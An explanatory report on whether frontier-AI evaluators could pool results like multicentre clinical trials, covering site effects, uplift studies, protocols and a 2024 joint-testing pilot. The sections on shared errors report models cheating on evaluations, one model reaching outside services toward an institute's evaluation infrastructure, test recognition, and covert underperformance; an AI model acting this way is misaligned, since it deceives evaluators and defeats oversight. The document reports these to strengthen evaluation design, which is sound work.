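# Can independent evaluators of frontier AI models pool their safety results as multicentre trials do?

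## How a multicentre trial works and how AI models are evaluated today

A multicentre trial is a clinical trial that several hospitals run together as one study. Researchers use such trials when one hospital could not answer a question alone, or when its answer might not hold elsewhere. Evaluators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, usually have no such arrangement. Developers, government institutes and private auditors often evaluate the same model, but each mostly uses its own methods, so a reader who wants an overall answer has to work it out from separate reports. Whether these evaluators could pool their results as hospitals do depends on what makes pooling work in medicine.

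### The parts of a multicentre trial

All the hospitals in a multicentre trial follow a common protocol, a written plan that the investigators fix before the first patient enters. They also collect their data under shared rules, so that "recovered" means the same thing in every hospital. A single coordinating centre then receives, checks and analyses all the data. *Multicenter Trial* (Farmer, 2024) quotes a definition from the international guideline on good clinical practice that requires only a single protocol and more than one site. But without shared data rules and a coordinating centre, each hospital would be left with its own small study, and someone would still have to work out how to combine the results.

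The most obvious reason to run a trial at many hospitals is speed. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for COVID-19, enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals between 19 March and 8 June 2020, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. On 16 June the investigators announced that the steroid dexamethasone lowered deaths, mostly among patients who needed ventilation or oxygen. The average hospital had enrolled about 64 patients in 81 days. At that rate, one hospital would have needed about 39 years to enrol as many as the whole trial did. One department at Oxford University coordinated the trial, and the protocol and statistical analysis plan were publicly available on the trial's website, according to *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*.

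The number of patients matters even more when the outcome is rare. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in a thousand, a hospital that gives it to 64 patients has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one case. Among 11,303 patients, doctors would expect about eleven cases.

A treatment that does well at one hospital may owe some of its success to that hospital's particular patients, equipment and habits. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the American edition of a guideline for drug trials in Europe, Japan and the United States, gives this concern as the second main reason for multicentre trials, after efficiency. Including more hospitals brings in a wider population and a broader range of clinical settings, which are closer to the conditions under which doctors will later use the drug. However, a more varied group of patients usually has to be larger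 for the trial to detect a given difference.

A multicentre trial randomly assigns the patients at each hospital to either the new treatment or the usual one. The FDA advises randomising separately at each hospital, so that every hospital has patients in both groups. If one hospital has sicker patients, they are in both of its groups, so the difference between the groups still reflects the treatment.

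Suppose that 30% of untreated patients die in one hospital and 10% in another, and that a drug prevents a fifth of the deaths in each. If the first hospital gave the drug to everyone and the second to no one, the death rates would be 24% with the drug and 10% without it, so the drug would appear to increase deaths. Comparisons within each hospital (30% against 24%, 10% against 8%) correctly show that it reduces them. In *The osteoarthritis prevention study (TOPS)*, a trial of diet and exercise at three American centres and one in Sydney, a web-based system assigns participants and keeps the two groups balanced within each site.

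### One test item from prompt to score

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a way of scoring what the model does with them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by an international network of government institutes, calls a single question or problem a test item and each attempt at it a "trial". This report uses "attempt" instead, to avoid confusion with multicentre trials.

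An item in a cybersecurity evaluation might give the model the code of a small file-sharing program and ask it to find and repair the flaw that lets a stranger read other people's files. Before the run, the evaluator chooses settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through the problem before it answers. The choice of company that hosts the model is also a setting of sorts because, as NAAIMES warns, the same underlying model can differ materially in capability from one provider to another.

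The model also gets tools, in this case a command line on a sandboxed computer. This is an isolated machine where the model can run the program and test repairs without affecting anything else. A system that plans a course of action and uses tools to carry it out is called an agent. Evaluators of agents must also choose a scaffold, the software that passes commands and results between the model and its tools.

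Eventually the model submits a repaired program and an explanation of the flaw. A short script can check whether the program still leaks files. Explanations are harder to check by script, so a second language model, called a judge model, scores the explanation against a rubric. Suppose the rubric gives one point for locating the flaw and one for explaining how a stranger could exploit it, and the script adds a third if the repair works. The judge model can be wrong, and NAAIMES tells evaluators to compare its scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

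The log contains the prompt, the settings, the model version, every command and its output, the final answer, and the judge's record. Evaluators need it because a score of zero alone does not show whether the model missed the flaw, refused to look for it, or lost its sandbox halfway through because of a software fault.

One attempt is rarely enough, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, even with the temperature at zero. If a model earns full marks on two of five attempts at an item, its average success rate is 40%. Its score is 100% under pass@5, which counts an item as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, and zero under a rule that requires a majority of attempts to succeed. Any of these rules can be right, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who fears a single successful attack might well prefer pass@5, which would not suit one who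 wants to know whether the model is reliable.

Before the scored run, evaluators who want to know what a model can do adjust prompts, tools and settings until it performs well, because a clumsy prompt can hide an ability the model has. NAAIMES wants evaluators to do this adjustment, called elicitation, on items kept separate from those used for the final score, and describes failure to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the practice. Tuning on the scored items fits the settings to those items, so the score becomes a poorer measure of what the model can do.

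### What different evaluations measure

The item above belongs to a capability test, which measures what a model can do. Other kinds of evaluation could use the same file-sharing program. A propensity test measures how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. For example, the evaluator might leave the answer key in a folder the model can access and count how often the model opens it. In a safeguard test, the evaluator acts as an attacker, asking for a way to break into somebody else's server and repeatedly rewording the request to see whether the developer's protections fail.

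A human uplift study measures how much the model helps people. One group of volunteers looks for the flaw with the model's help, another uses only internet search, and the researchers compare the groups' results. Of all these designs, it is the closest to a clinical trial because researchers can assign its human participants to groups at random.

These differences determine which results evaluators can sensibly average. If two evaluators give the same model the same prompt and it refuses to help, the refusal counts as a failure in a capability test but a success in a safeguard test. Shared guidance is also much more developed for some kinds of test than for others. The NAAIMES guide covers automated evaluations, mostly of capability, and leaves propensity tests, safeguard tests, uplift studies and agents to other documents or later work.

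### Who evaluates models in late 2026

In the comparison with medicine, a site is any organisation that runs an evaluation itself. Sites include developers testing their own models, government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and third-party evaluators, which are not part of the company whose model they test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website, adds independent researchers and points out that evaluators with such different roles and interests also differ in what they disclose.

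Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Some of those doubts are political. Curi (2026) noted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

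On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access was much narrower than the company had promised. In its reply, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

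The gap extends beyond that one programme. In early 2026 CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance for automated tests, saying that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Each site normally picks its own items, prompts, tools, judge model and number of attempts. When two sites report different scores for the same model, the difference may come from the model's variability or from any of those choices. The site effect is the part of the difference that comes from where and how the test was run.

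The body behind the guide is the main attempt by governments to develop common methods. Ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or simply the Network), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership was the same when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network has published three joint testing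 exercises, the first two of which AISI dates to November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led the third, which dealt with agents. Its subjects included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Every participant that AISI names in the third exercise represents a government or the European Commission, and the United States is not among them.

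### The argument for pooling

Pooling results means combining results from several sites into one estimate. The argument for pooling AI evaluation results as hospitals pool patient results rests on four premises.

1. *The sites measure the same quantity.* FDA states the medical version: the usual calculations of how many patients a trial needs assume that the treatment differences in all centres are "unbiased estimates of the same quantity". For AI models this means at least the same version of the model, the same safeguards and the same way of counting success. In the cybersecurity example, one site could report 40% and another 100% from identical attempts, and their average, 70%, would describe nothing.

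2. *The sites' errors are at least partly independent.* If five sites each miss the true value by about four percentage points, in unrelated directions, their average will typically miss by less than two. If all five use a judge model that overrates confident answers, the average is overrated too. That is a shared error, and agreement between the sites does not reveal it. The model itself can be the cause, since its behaviour may change when something in the prompt suggests a test.

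3. *The differences between sites are small, or analysts can model them.* Chance alone makes results vary a little. Variation beyond that is heterogeneity, and it is manageable when analysts know where it comes from, for instance because one site allowed the model twice as many steps as the others. Medicine has no easy way out when they do not. Where a treatment's effect truly differs from centre to centre, FDA calls the interpretation of the overall effect "controversial".

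4. *A coordinating centre can obtain the data and has the authority to analyse them.* Hospitals in a trial agree to this when they join. Evaluators of AI models hold logs that may contain a developer's secrets or details useful to an attacker, and they may not be free to pass them on. OpenAI's embedded assessors, for example, can publish their findings only after the company has removed confidential information, NPR reports.

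A pooled result deserves more trust than the result of any single site if all four premises hold. But if the sites measure different things or share an error, pooling will make the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

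## What another site adds when every site tests the same model

A hospital that joins a trial adds new patients, but an organisation that joins an AI evaluation usually tests the same model as everyone else, often with the same questions. In 2026, for example, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of a single model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When the model is the same at every site, what another site adds depends on how the sites otherwise differ.

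### One sample, many laboratories

When every site tests the same model, the closest counterpart is an interlaboratory study in measurement science rather than a multicentre trial in medicine. In an interlaboratory study, many laboratories use the same method on identical samples, for instance to measure the sulfur in portions of one batch of fuel, and the organisers look at how far the results differ. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), part of the International Organization for Standardization's standard 5725 for such studies, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator repeats the measurement in the same laboratory, on the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, apply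 the same method to identical samples.

For a language model, repeatability is how closely one team's results agree when it reruns its own code with the same settings. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when a second organisation carries out the same written plan on its own machines. Suppose that a site's score on a 100-question test varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that the sites' long-run averages also differ with a standard deviation of 3. Two runs at one site will then differ by less than about 8 points 95% of the time, and single runs at two different sites by less than about 12. If one institute reports 52% and another 61%, the 9-point gap is not yet a reason to think that either made a mistake.

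In ISO's basic model, each result is the sum of a general mean, a laboratory component and a random error. The laboratory component, which an AI evaluator would call the site effect, is defined relative to the average of all laboratories, so it doesn't show whether that average is right. If the method is wrong, every laboratory is wrong in the same way, which ISO calls the bias of the measurement method. An earlier edition, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), gives the example of a method that consistently fails to extract all the sulfur from a compound. A hundred laboratories could use that method and agree closely on a sulfur figure that is too low.

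Chemists can find such a bias by measuring a sample with a known sulfur content. Nobody has a certified value for a frontier model's ability to break into servers, so evaluators can estimate the differences between sites much more easily than the error that all sites share.

Even the differences between sites are hard to estimate with few sites. According to the 1994 edition, its 95% limits may be considerably off when fewer than 30 laboratories take part, and the Network has ten members. If four sites' averages show a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 1.7 to 11 points.

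### The questions are a sample too

A laboratory that measures sulfur wants to know about sulfur. An evaluator who sets a model 100 cybersecurity tasks usually wants to know about more than those 100. They stand for a much larger range of tasks that somebody might give the model, and a different 100 would have produced a different score. If *k* sites each run the same *n* items *r* times, and the various errors are independent of one another, the uncertainty of the overall average is

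variance of the mean score = item variance/*n* + site variance/*k* + site-by-item variance/(*kn*) + run variance/(*knr*)

The item variance reflects how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. The site variance comes from the site effects. The site-by-item variance arises when a site's set-up affects only some items, for instance because its sandbox lacks a program that ten of the tasks need. The run variance comes from chance differences between attempts at the same item. Adding sites reduces every term except the first, which does not contain *k*.

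This example assumes 100 shared items, an item standard deviation of 40 percentage points and a site standard deviation of 3, and leaves out the last two terms. With one site, the item part of the variance is 40²/100 = 16 and the site part is 3² = 9. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is √25 = 5.0 points. The table compares this one-site design with other ways of organising the work.

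| Design | Item part | Site part | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 items | 16 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Four sites, the same 100 items | 16 | 2.25 | 4.3 |
| Any number of sites, the same 100 items | 16 | approaches 0 | never below 4.0 |
| One site, 400 items | 4 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Four sites, 50 shared items and 50 of its own at each | 6.4 | 2.25 | 2.9 |
| Four sites, each with its own 100 items | 4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

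Three more sites with the same questions cut the standard error by less than a sixth. One site would cut it further by writing 300 more questions. Four sites that each bring new questions do best, because this design averages out differences in both item difficulty and site habits. Including the omitted terms changes little. With a site-by-item standard deviation of 10, a run standard deviation of 30 and five runs of each item, the standard errors in the first two rows become 5.3 and 4.4.

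The calculation changes if only those 100 items matter, perhaps because they make up a well-known benchmark. The item term then drops out, and four sites halve the standard error from 3.0 to 1.5. Adding questions does not remove a single site's own effect from its result, and the site cannot detect that effect without another site's results. A second site is therefore valuable as a check even when it adds little precision.

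That check works best if the sites share some questions. When every question differs, a low score at one site may come from harder questions or from a badly configured sandbox, and analysts cannot easily tell which. The design with 50 shared and 50 private questions at each site is only 0.4 points less precise than one with entirely separate sets, if analysts weight the 250 distinct questions equally. It also lets them measure how far the sites differ on identical questions.

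### Errors that every site shares

Shared questions are one reason the errors of different sites can be correlated. If the errors of any two sites have correlation ρ, the average of *k* sites is only as precise as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five sites are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent sites. Averaging across the five then reduces the four-point misses only to about 3.1 points, compared with less than two if the errors were independent. Adding more sites soon stops helping, since even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones at this correlation. In the four-site design with the same 100 items, 16 of the 25 units of each site's variance are common to all, so the correlation is 0.64 and the four sites are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Sites cannot work out ρ from how close their scores are, because an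 error they all share does not make their scores differ.

Evaluators working separately can share an error if they take their questions from the same source. The NAAIMES guide, written for evaluators who use existing tests, recommends that most of them begin by surveying public benchmarks, many of which come installed with popular evaluation software. Five small organisations that follow this sensible advice may well choose the same benchmark. If the developer's training data included the answers, the model will score too high at all five. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, and notes that using more diverse items makes the result less likely to be affected by a quirk the items share.

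The model can also cause an error that every site shares, for example by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Cheating meant any action that the rules prohibited or that fell outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the evaluation software for the answer. All five models in the analysis tried it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. These are minimum figures because the language model that AISI used as a monitor may have missed some cases.

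AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concluded that the way the developer trained the model matters a great deal. If so, the model will have the same tendency to cheat at every site. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs. Suppose it could honestly solve 40% of the tasks and, in the worst case, every attempt to cheat succeeded unnoticed. It would then score about 48%. That error of nearly eight points would appear at all four sites, and it is much larger than the improvement from 5.0 to 4.3 that three extra sites provide. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating affected its published results.

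Precautions differ from site to site, however, so the error need not be the same everywhere. A sandbox without internet access blocks one way to cheat. A site that only asked the model whether it had cheated would miss a lot, because the models in AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough either, since the models often did not mention the cheating there. AISI cites an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit evaluator, as one that cheating significantly affected. Sites that all use the same monitor will probably overlook the same runs, but if they look for cheating in different ways, a gap between their scores may be the first sign of it.

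A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, setting off a security alert. If several sites had received that task as part of a common package, each would have had the same flaw and the same model trying to get round it.

Test recognition is a worse problem for propensity tests than for most others. A model might open a folder with the answer key in 20% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, but in only 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises three tests in four, the evaluator will observe a rate of 6.5% rather than 20%. Every site that uses the same scenario will find about the same rate, so adding sites will make the wrong estimate look more certain.

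Covert underperformance, in which a model does worse than it can without saying so, lowers capability scores instead. Models can do this selectively, on questions about dangerous abilities. A model that could solve 60% of a set of tasks but deliberately fails a third of those will score 40% at every site. Better elicitation may recover some of the difference, but sites that all use the same elicitation procedure will share its failures. Both problems are reasons for sites to build their tests differently. A model that recognises one site's scenario from an artificial detail may not recognise another's, and the two results will then differ.

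### Sites that bring their own data

The sites in the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge differed in the way that hospitals in a trial do. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 41 algorithms that outline brain tumours on MRI scans, using patients from 32 institutions on six continents. The law often prevents hospitals from releasing scans, so the algorithms were run at the institutions using the MedPerf platform. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, by the platform's developers, describes the exercise. Test cases from eight of the institutions came from an earlier competition. The other 24 institutions were new, and the number of test cases rose more than fourfold.

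The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how far an algorithm's outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Two experts who outline the same tumour reach about 0.83 on average. The top-ranked algorithm had a median above 0.9 at most institutions, so an overall summary would have been favourable, but performance dropped at several institutions. The leading algorithms scored similarly within any one institution, while each algorithm's scores varied much more between institutions. Testing at another hospital would therefore have revealed more about how well such software works in practice than testing another algorithm.

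In some of the bad cases that Zenk and colleagues examined, algorithms had mistaken bright areas caused by another disease for swelling around the tumour, or had missed a small tumour region separate from the main one. Some failures occurred at institutions that had also contributed training data, so unfamiliar scanners and patients cannot be the whole explanation. Repeating the test on the original scans would not have revealed the failures that appeared only in the new patients.

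Testing at 32 institutions did not remove errors that the sites shared. One of the organisers inspected the experts' outlines for 1,201 patients and found major mistakes in 125 of them. More subtly, annotators had labelled blood as tumour in 43 cases, probably because both look bright on some scans. The training data contain the same mistake, so an algorithm that had learned it would be marked correct for repeating it. Zenk and colleagues suggest this could explain why the results hardly changed when they excluded such cases.

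For frontier models, the nearest equivalent to a hospital's own patients is a private set of questions. An institute could write tasks about the software that its country's power stations use and keep them secret from developers and other sites. Sites can also test in different languages, as they did in the Network's second joint exercise. If one site tests a model in Swahili and another tests it in Japanese, each learns something the other does not. Averaging their results to describe performance across languages could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

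Red teams, which play the part of attackers, also add something new if their members have different skills and ideas. Suppose each of four teams has a 30% chance of finding a way past a model's safeguards. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If they all try the same list of published attacks, that chance may be little more than 30%. Averaging the teams' results is of limited use, because one team's success proves that the safeguards can fail, even if the other three teams find no way past them.

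### Uplift trials as real multicentre trials

In a human uplift study, each new site brings new participants, as a new hospital does in a multicentre trial. If each site also randomises its own participants, as hospitals do, comparing the groups within each site removes much of the site's own effect on the results. An ordinary model evaluation score has no control group, so the site effect can't be removed this way.

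Yet the largest such trial of laboratory work so far had one site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The novices worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

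Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it. The trial had too few successes to show whether the models helped. The investigators had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, four laboratories with as many participants each would together have had about a 79% chance, if the effect was the same in all of them.

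Hong and colleagues had only one laboratory, so they combined the evidence across tasks rather than sites. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, a result compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. More sites would also have broadened the range of participants. All of the participants came from greater Boston and 81% were undergraduates, so they were not representative of the people who might misuse a model.

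Smaller studies are common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists trials with 8, 10 and 30 participants. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with Kimi K3 as an aid to novices who had to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. If one more person with Beam had scored above zero, the two counts would have been equal.

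Researchers can enlarge a study done on paper or at a computer by recruiting more people, without adding a second laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for computer-based biology tasks and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. This effect is far larger than the one Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. The two studies set different tasks, so averaging their results would not give a better estimate of either effect.

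Education researchers are already planning AI trials on the scale of a multicentre trial. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces randomised trials for 2027 in up to 51, 63 and 20 English secondary schools. The largest will compare science revision with guided AI, with standard AI and without AI. Schools already have pupils, classrooms and teachers, whereas a biology trial needs a secure laboratory and people who can run it for weeks.

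A further obstacle is that models soon go out of date. A reanalysis by two research organisations, SecureBio and RAND, found that the models in the Cambridge trial had often given participants incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). By 2026, newer models gave more accurate advice. Running the trial in four laboratories in 2025 would have produced a more precise estimate, but only for the older models. This is a reason to run several sites at once rather than one after another.

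*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that such trials should ideally take place every six months. It identifies a shortage of talent, especially in operations, as the main barrier, rather than cost, and recommends pooling efforts to build dedicated teams. A trial at four laboratories would need these staff at all four sites at the same time.

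## The common protocol

Hospitals in a multicentre trial differ in their staff, equipment and patients, but they all follow a common protocol, in which the investigators set the dose and define recovery before the trial begins. An AI evaluation run at several sites also needs a common protocol. Writing one presents an added difficulty, because instructions strict enough to make results comparable across sites may also prevent evaluators from finding some of the model's capabilities.

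### What a protocol fixes in advance

The current rules for trial protocols are in the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's edition of the international guideline. Under these rules, the protocol for a trial of a drug to prevent strokes would state the question, which patients may enter, the dose and schedule, and which other medicines patients may or may not take. It would also name the main outcome, such as a stroke within two years, and explain how doctors will measure it. The investigators also have to justify the number of patients and describe the statistical analysis, including any early looks at the results and the handling of missing data. The investigator at each hospital signs the protocol or an equivalent contract.

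All this is fixed early because people who choose later can let the results guide them. If investigators measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Investigators who had not named a main outcome could then report that one. A developer with results on 20 benchmarks can similarly choose which to report.

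Most items in a trial protocol have a counterpart in an AI evaluation. The examples in the table come from an imaginary cybersecurity evaluation in which a model has to find and repair flaws in programs. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write.

| Trial protocol | AI evaluation protocol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the score should show | Can the model repair flaws in small server programs without help? |
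| Eligible patients | Choice of items | 100 unpublished programs |
| Drug | Model version, host and safeguards | One dated version on the developer's own service, misuse filters off |
| Dose and schedule | Prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, token limit | One prompt, high effort, 200,000 tokens per attempt |
| Other medicines allowed | Tools and internet access | A command line, no internet |
| Outcomes | Scoring rule | One point each for locating, explaining and repairing the flaw |
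| Number of patients | Number of items and runs | Five runs of each item |
| Stopping rules | When an attempt or the whole evaluation ends | An attempt ends when the model submits or runs out of tokens; everything stops if the model reaches a real outside system |
| Analysis | Averaging and lost attempts | Mean over all runs; sites repeat attempts lost to sandbox faults |

Some of these choices need more care than their equivalents in medicine. A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a hosting service may serve a compressed or badly configured copy of a model. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to test a few items and check that their scores roughly match published ones. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that American officials consider internet access especially important, since a model can look up the answers. CAISI also wants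 evaluators to standardise what an agent may do on each benchmark, partly because clear limits make cheating easier to catch.

Stopping rules can change a score a lot. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of attempts at every item. One site makes five attempts at each item and reports an average success rate of 40%. Another site, to save money, moves on as soon as the model succeeds, with a maximum of five attempts. An item solved at the first attempt then counts as 100%, one solved at the second as 50%, and so on. The second site's average over all items is 60%, although both sites used the same model and prompt.

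### Amendments and deviations

Investigators sometimes have to amend the protocol after a trial has started. Each amendment has its own number and date. Under EMA's rules, an ethics committee has to approve it before anyone acts on it, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to patients or, where regulations allow, concerns only logistics or administration. A deviation is a departure from the protocol, such as a blood test taken a week late. The investigator records every deviation. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, sets criteria for which deviations are important, meaning that they could seriously affect the reliability of the data or the patients' rights, safety or well-being. The investigator also has to explain each important deviation and try to prevent a repeat.

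A developer might replace the tested version of a model halfway through an AI evaluation. If all the sites agree to move to the new version, that is an amendment, and analysts should keep the earlier results separate. If one site's host switches versions without notice, that is an important deviation at that site. A site that shuts down a run because the model started running code on an outside service, as happened in one AISI test, would be acting under the equivalent of the hazard exception. No ethics committee oversees ordinary model evaluations, so the sites would have to give another body, most naturally the coordinating centre, the power to approve amendments.

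Two provisions in the medical guideline would spare evaluators a lot of paperwork. Investigators can write an acceptable range into the protocol instead of a single value, which means fewer deviations. The sponsor can also set tolerance limits for the whole trial. For example, sites might agree that sandbox faults may spoil up to 2% of attempts. If faults spoiled 9%, the sites would have to find out whether there was a systematic problem.

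NAAIMES recommends numbering the changes by a convention from software engineering. In a label such as v1.0.0, evaluators raise the first number for a significant design change, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix. The convention could mislead readers who assume that bug fixes hardly affect results. In the Network's first joint exercise, one such fix changed a score by more than six points.

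### Registering the plan

A plan kept in the evaluator's own files is weak protection against choices made afterwards, since nobody else can check when it was written. In preregistration, researchers record their plan before they collect any data, usually where others can later compare it with the results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues say in *PREP-Eval* that most jurisdictions require this for clinical trials, and they propose a similar procedure for AI. They argue that AI developers have incentives like those of drug companies, which often buried or played down evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. In recent reports from large developers, they found little explanation of why the developers had chosen particular benchmarks, or whether the developers had run others and left them out. Their procedure lets evaluators change the plan if they document and justify the change.

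The reporting scheme in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has fields for the hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules, deviations the plan allows, and score the evaluators expected. NAAIMES goes further in one respect, because by its definition evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they begin to set up the model.

Preregistration is still rare in AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* checked 635 benchmarks and found the preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of them, according to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a project page on the funding site Manifund.

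*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* points out that registering a test does not guarantee that it measures what researchers mean to measure, and that fixing too much in advance can be needlessly restrictive.

### The pilot of November 2024

In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the sites agreed on benchmarks but not on a full protocol. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, and their technical experts met weekly. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the members knew their benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models, but used them because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama. Each team documented its settings, and the Network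 ran the model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect.

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first result was 89.9% correct, compared with 94.8% for the United Kingdom and 96.4% for the United States.

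The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the token limits on the model's reasoning and to output parsing, the step in which a script picks the final answer out of the model's text. A low token limit can cut a model off before it reaches its answer, and a crude parser can miss a correct answer because the model wrote "18 dollars" instead of "$18". After the corrections, Singapore's figure was 96.2%. The measured error rate had fallen from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the apparent failures had come from the settings.

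The teams looked for a fault because their scores differed. If a common protocol had required all three teams to use Singapore's original parser and token limit, they would probably all have reported about 90%. They could have found this shared error by reading the transcripts, but not by comparing their scores.

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, so a model that makes up an answer to one of them loses marks. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here measures how closely the words of the model's answer match those of a reference answer.

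| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

This time the gap came from the prompts rather than a bug. The teams had written different prompts to see how much the wording would matter, and the American team had spent extra time improving its own. Because that team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the result does not show how much each contributed.

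Only the American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples of reasoning in the prompt were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap. The members suggested writing examples in each language in future, which would make the prompts less uniform but perhaps fairer.

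The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded from the exercise as a whole that small differences in method can have a large impact. The discussions that followed covered preregistering experiments and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### Comparable results or the model's best

A detailed protocol with a tested parser and token limit would have solved the problem on GSM8K. On SQuAD 2.0, whoever wrote the protocol would first have had to decide whose prompt to use. The sites would have agreed equally well with either prompt, but every site would have reported a score of about 73 with the British one and about 83 with the American one.

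The lower figure is the wrong one for judging whether a model is capable of something dangerous, because an attacker can improve a prompt too. A fixed prompt can also favour one model over another, since wording that suits one model may work badly for its successor.

Each site could instead choose its own methods for eliciting a model's capabilities. UK AISI lists several techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. These reveal more of what a model can do, but the score also depends on the team's skill and patience. If one site reports 73 for one model and another reports 83 for a different model, a reader cannot tell whether the second model is more capable or had better evaluators.

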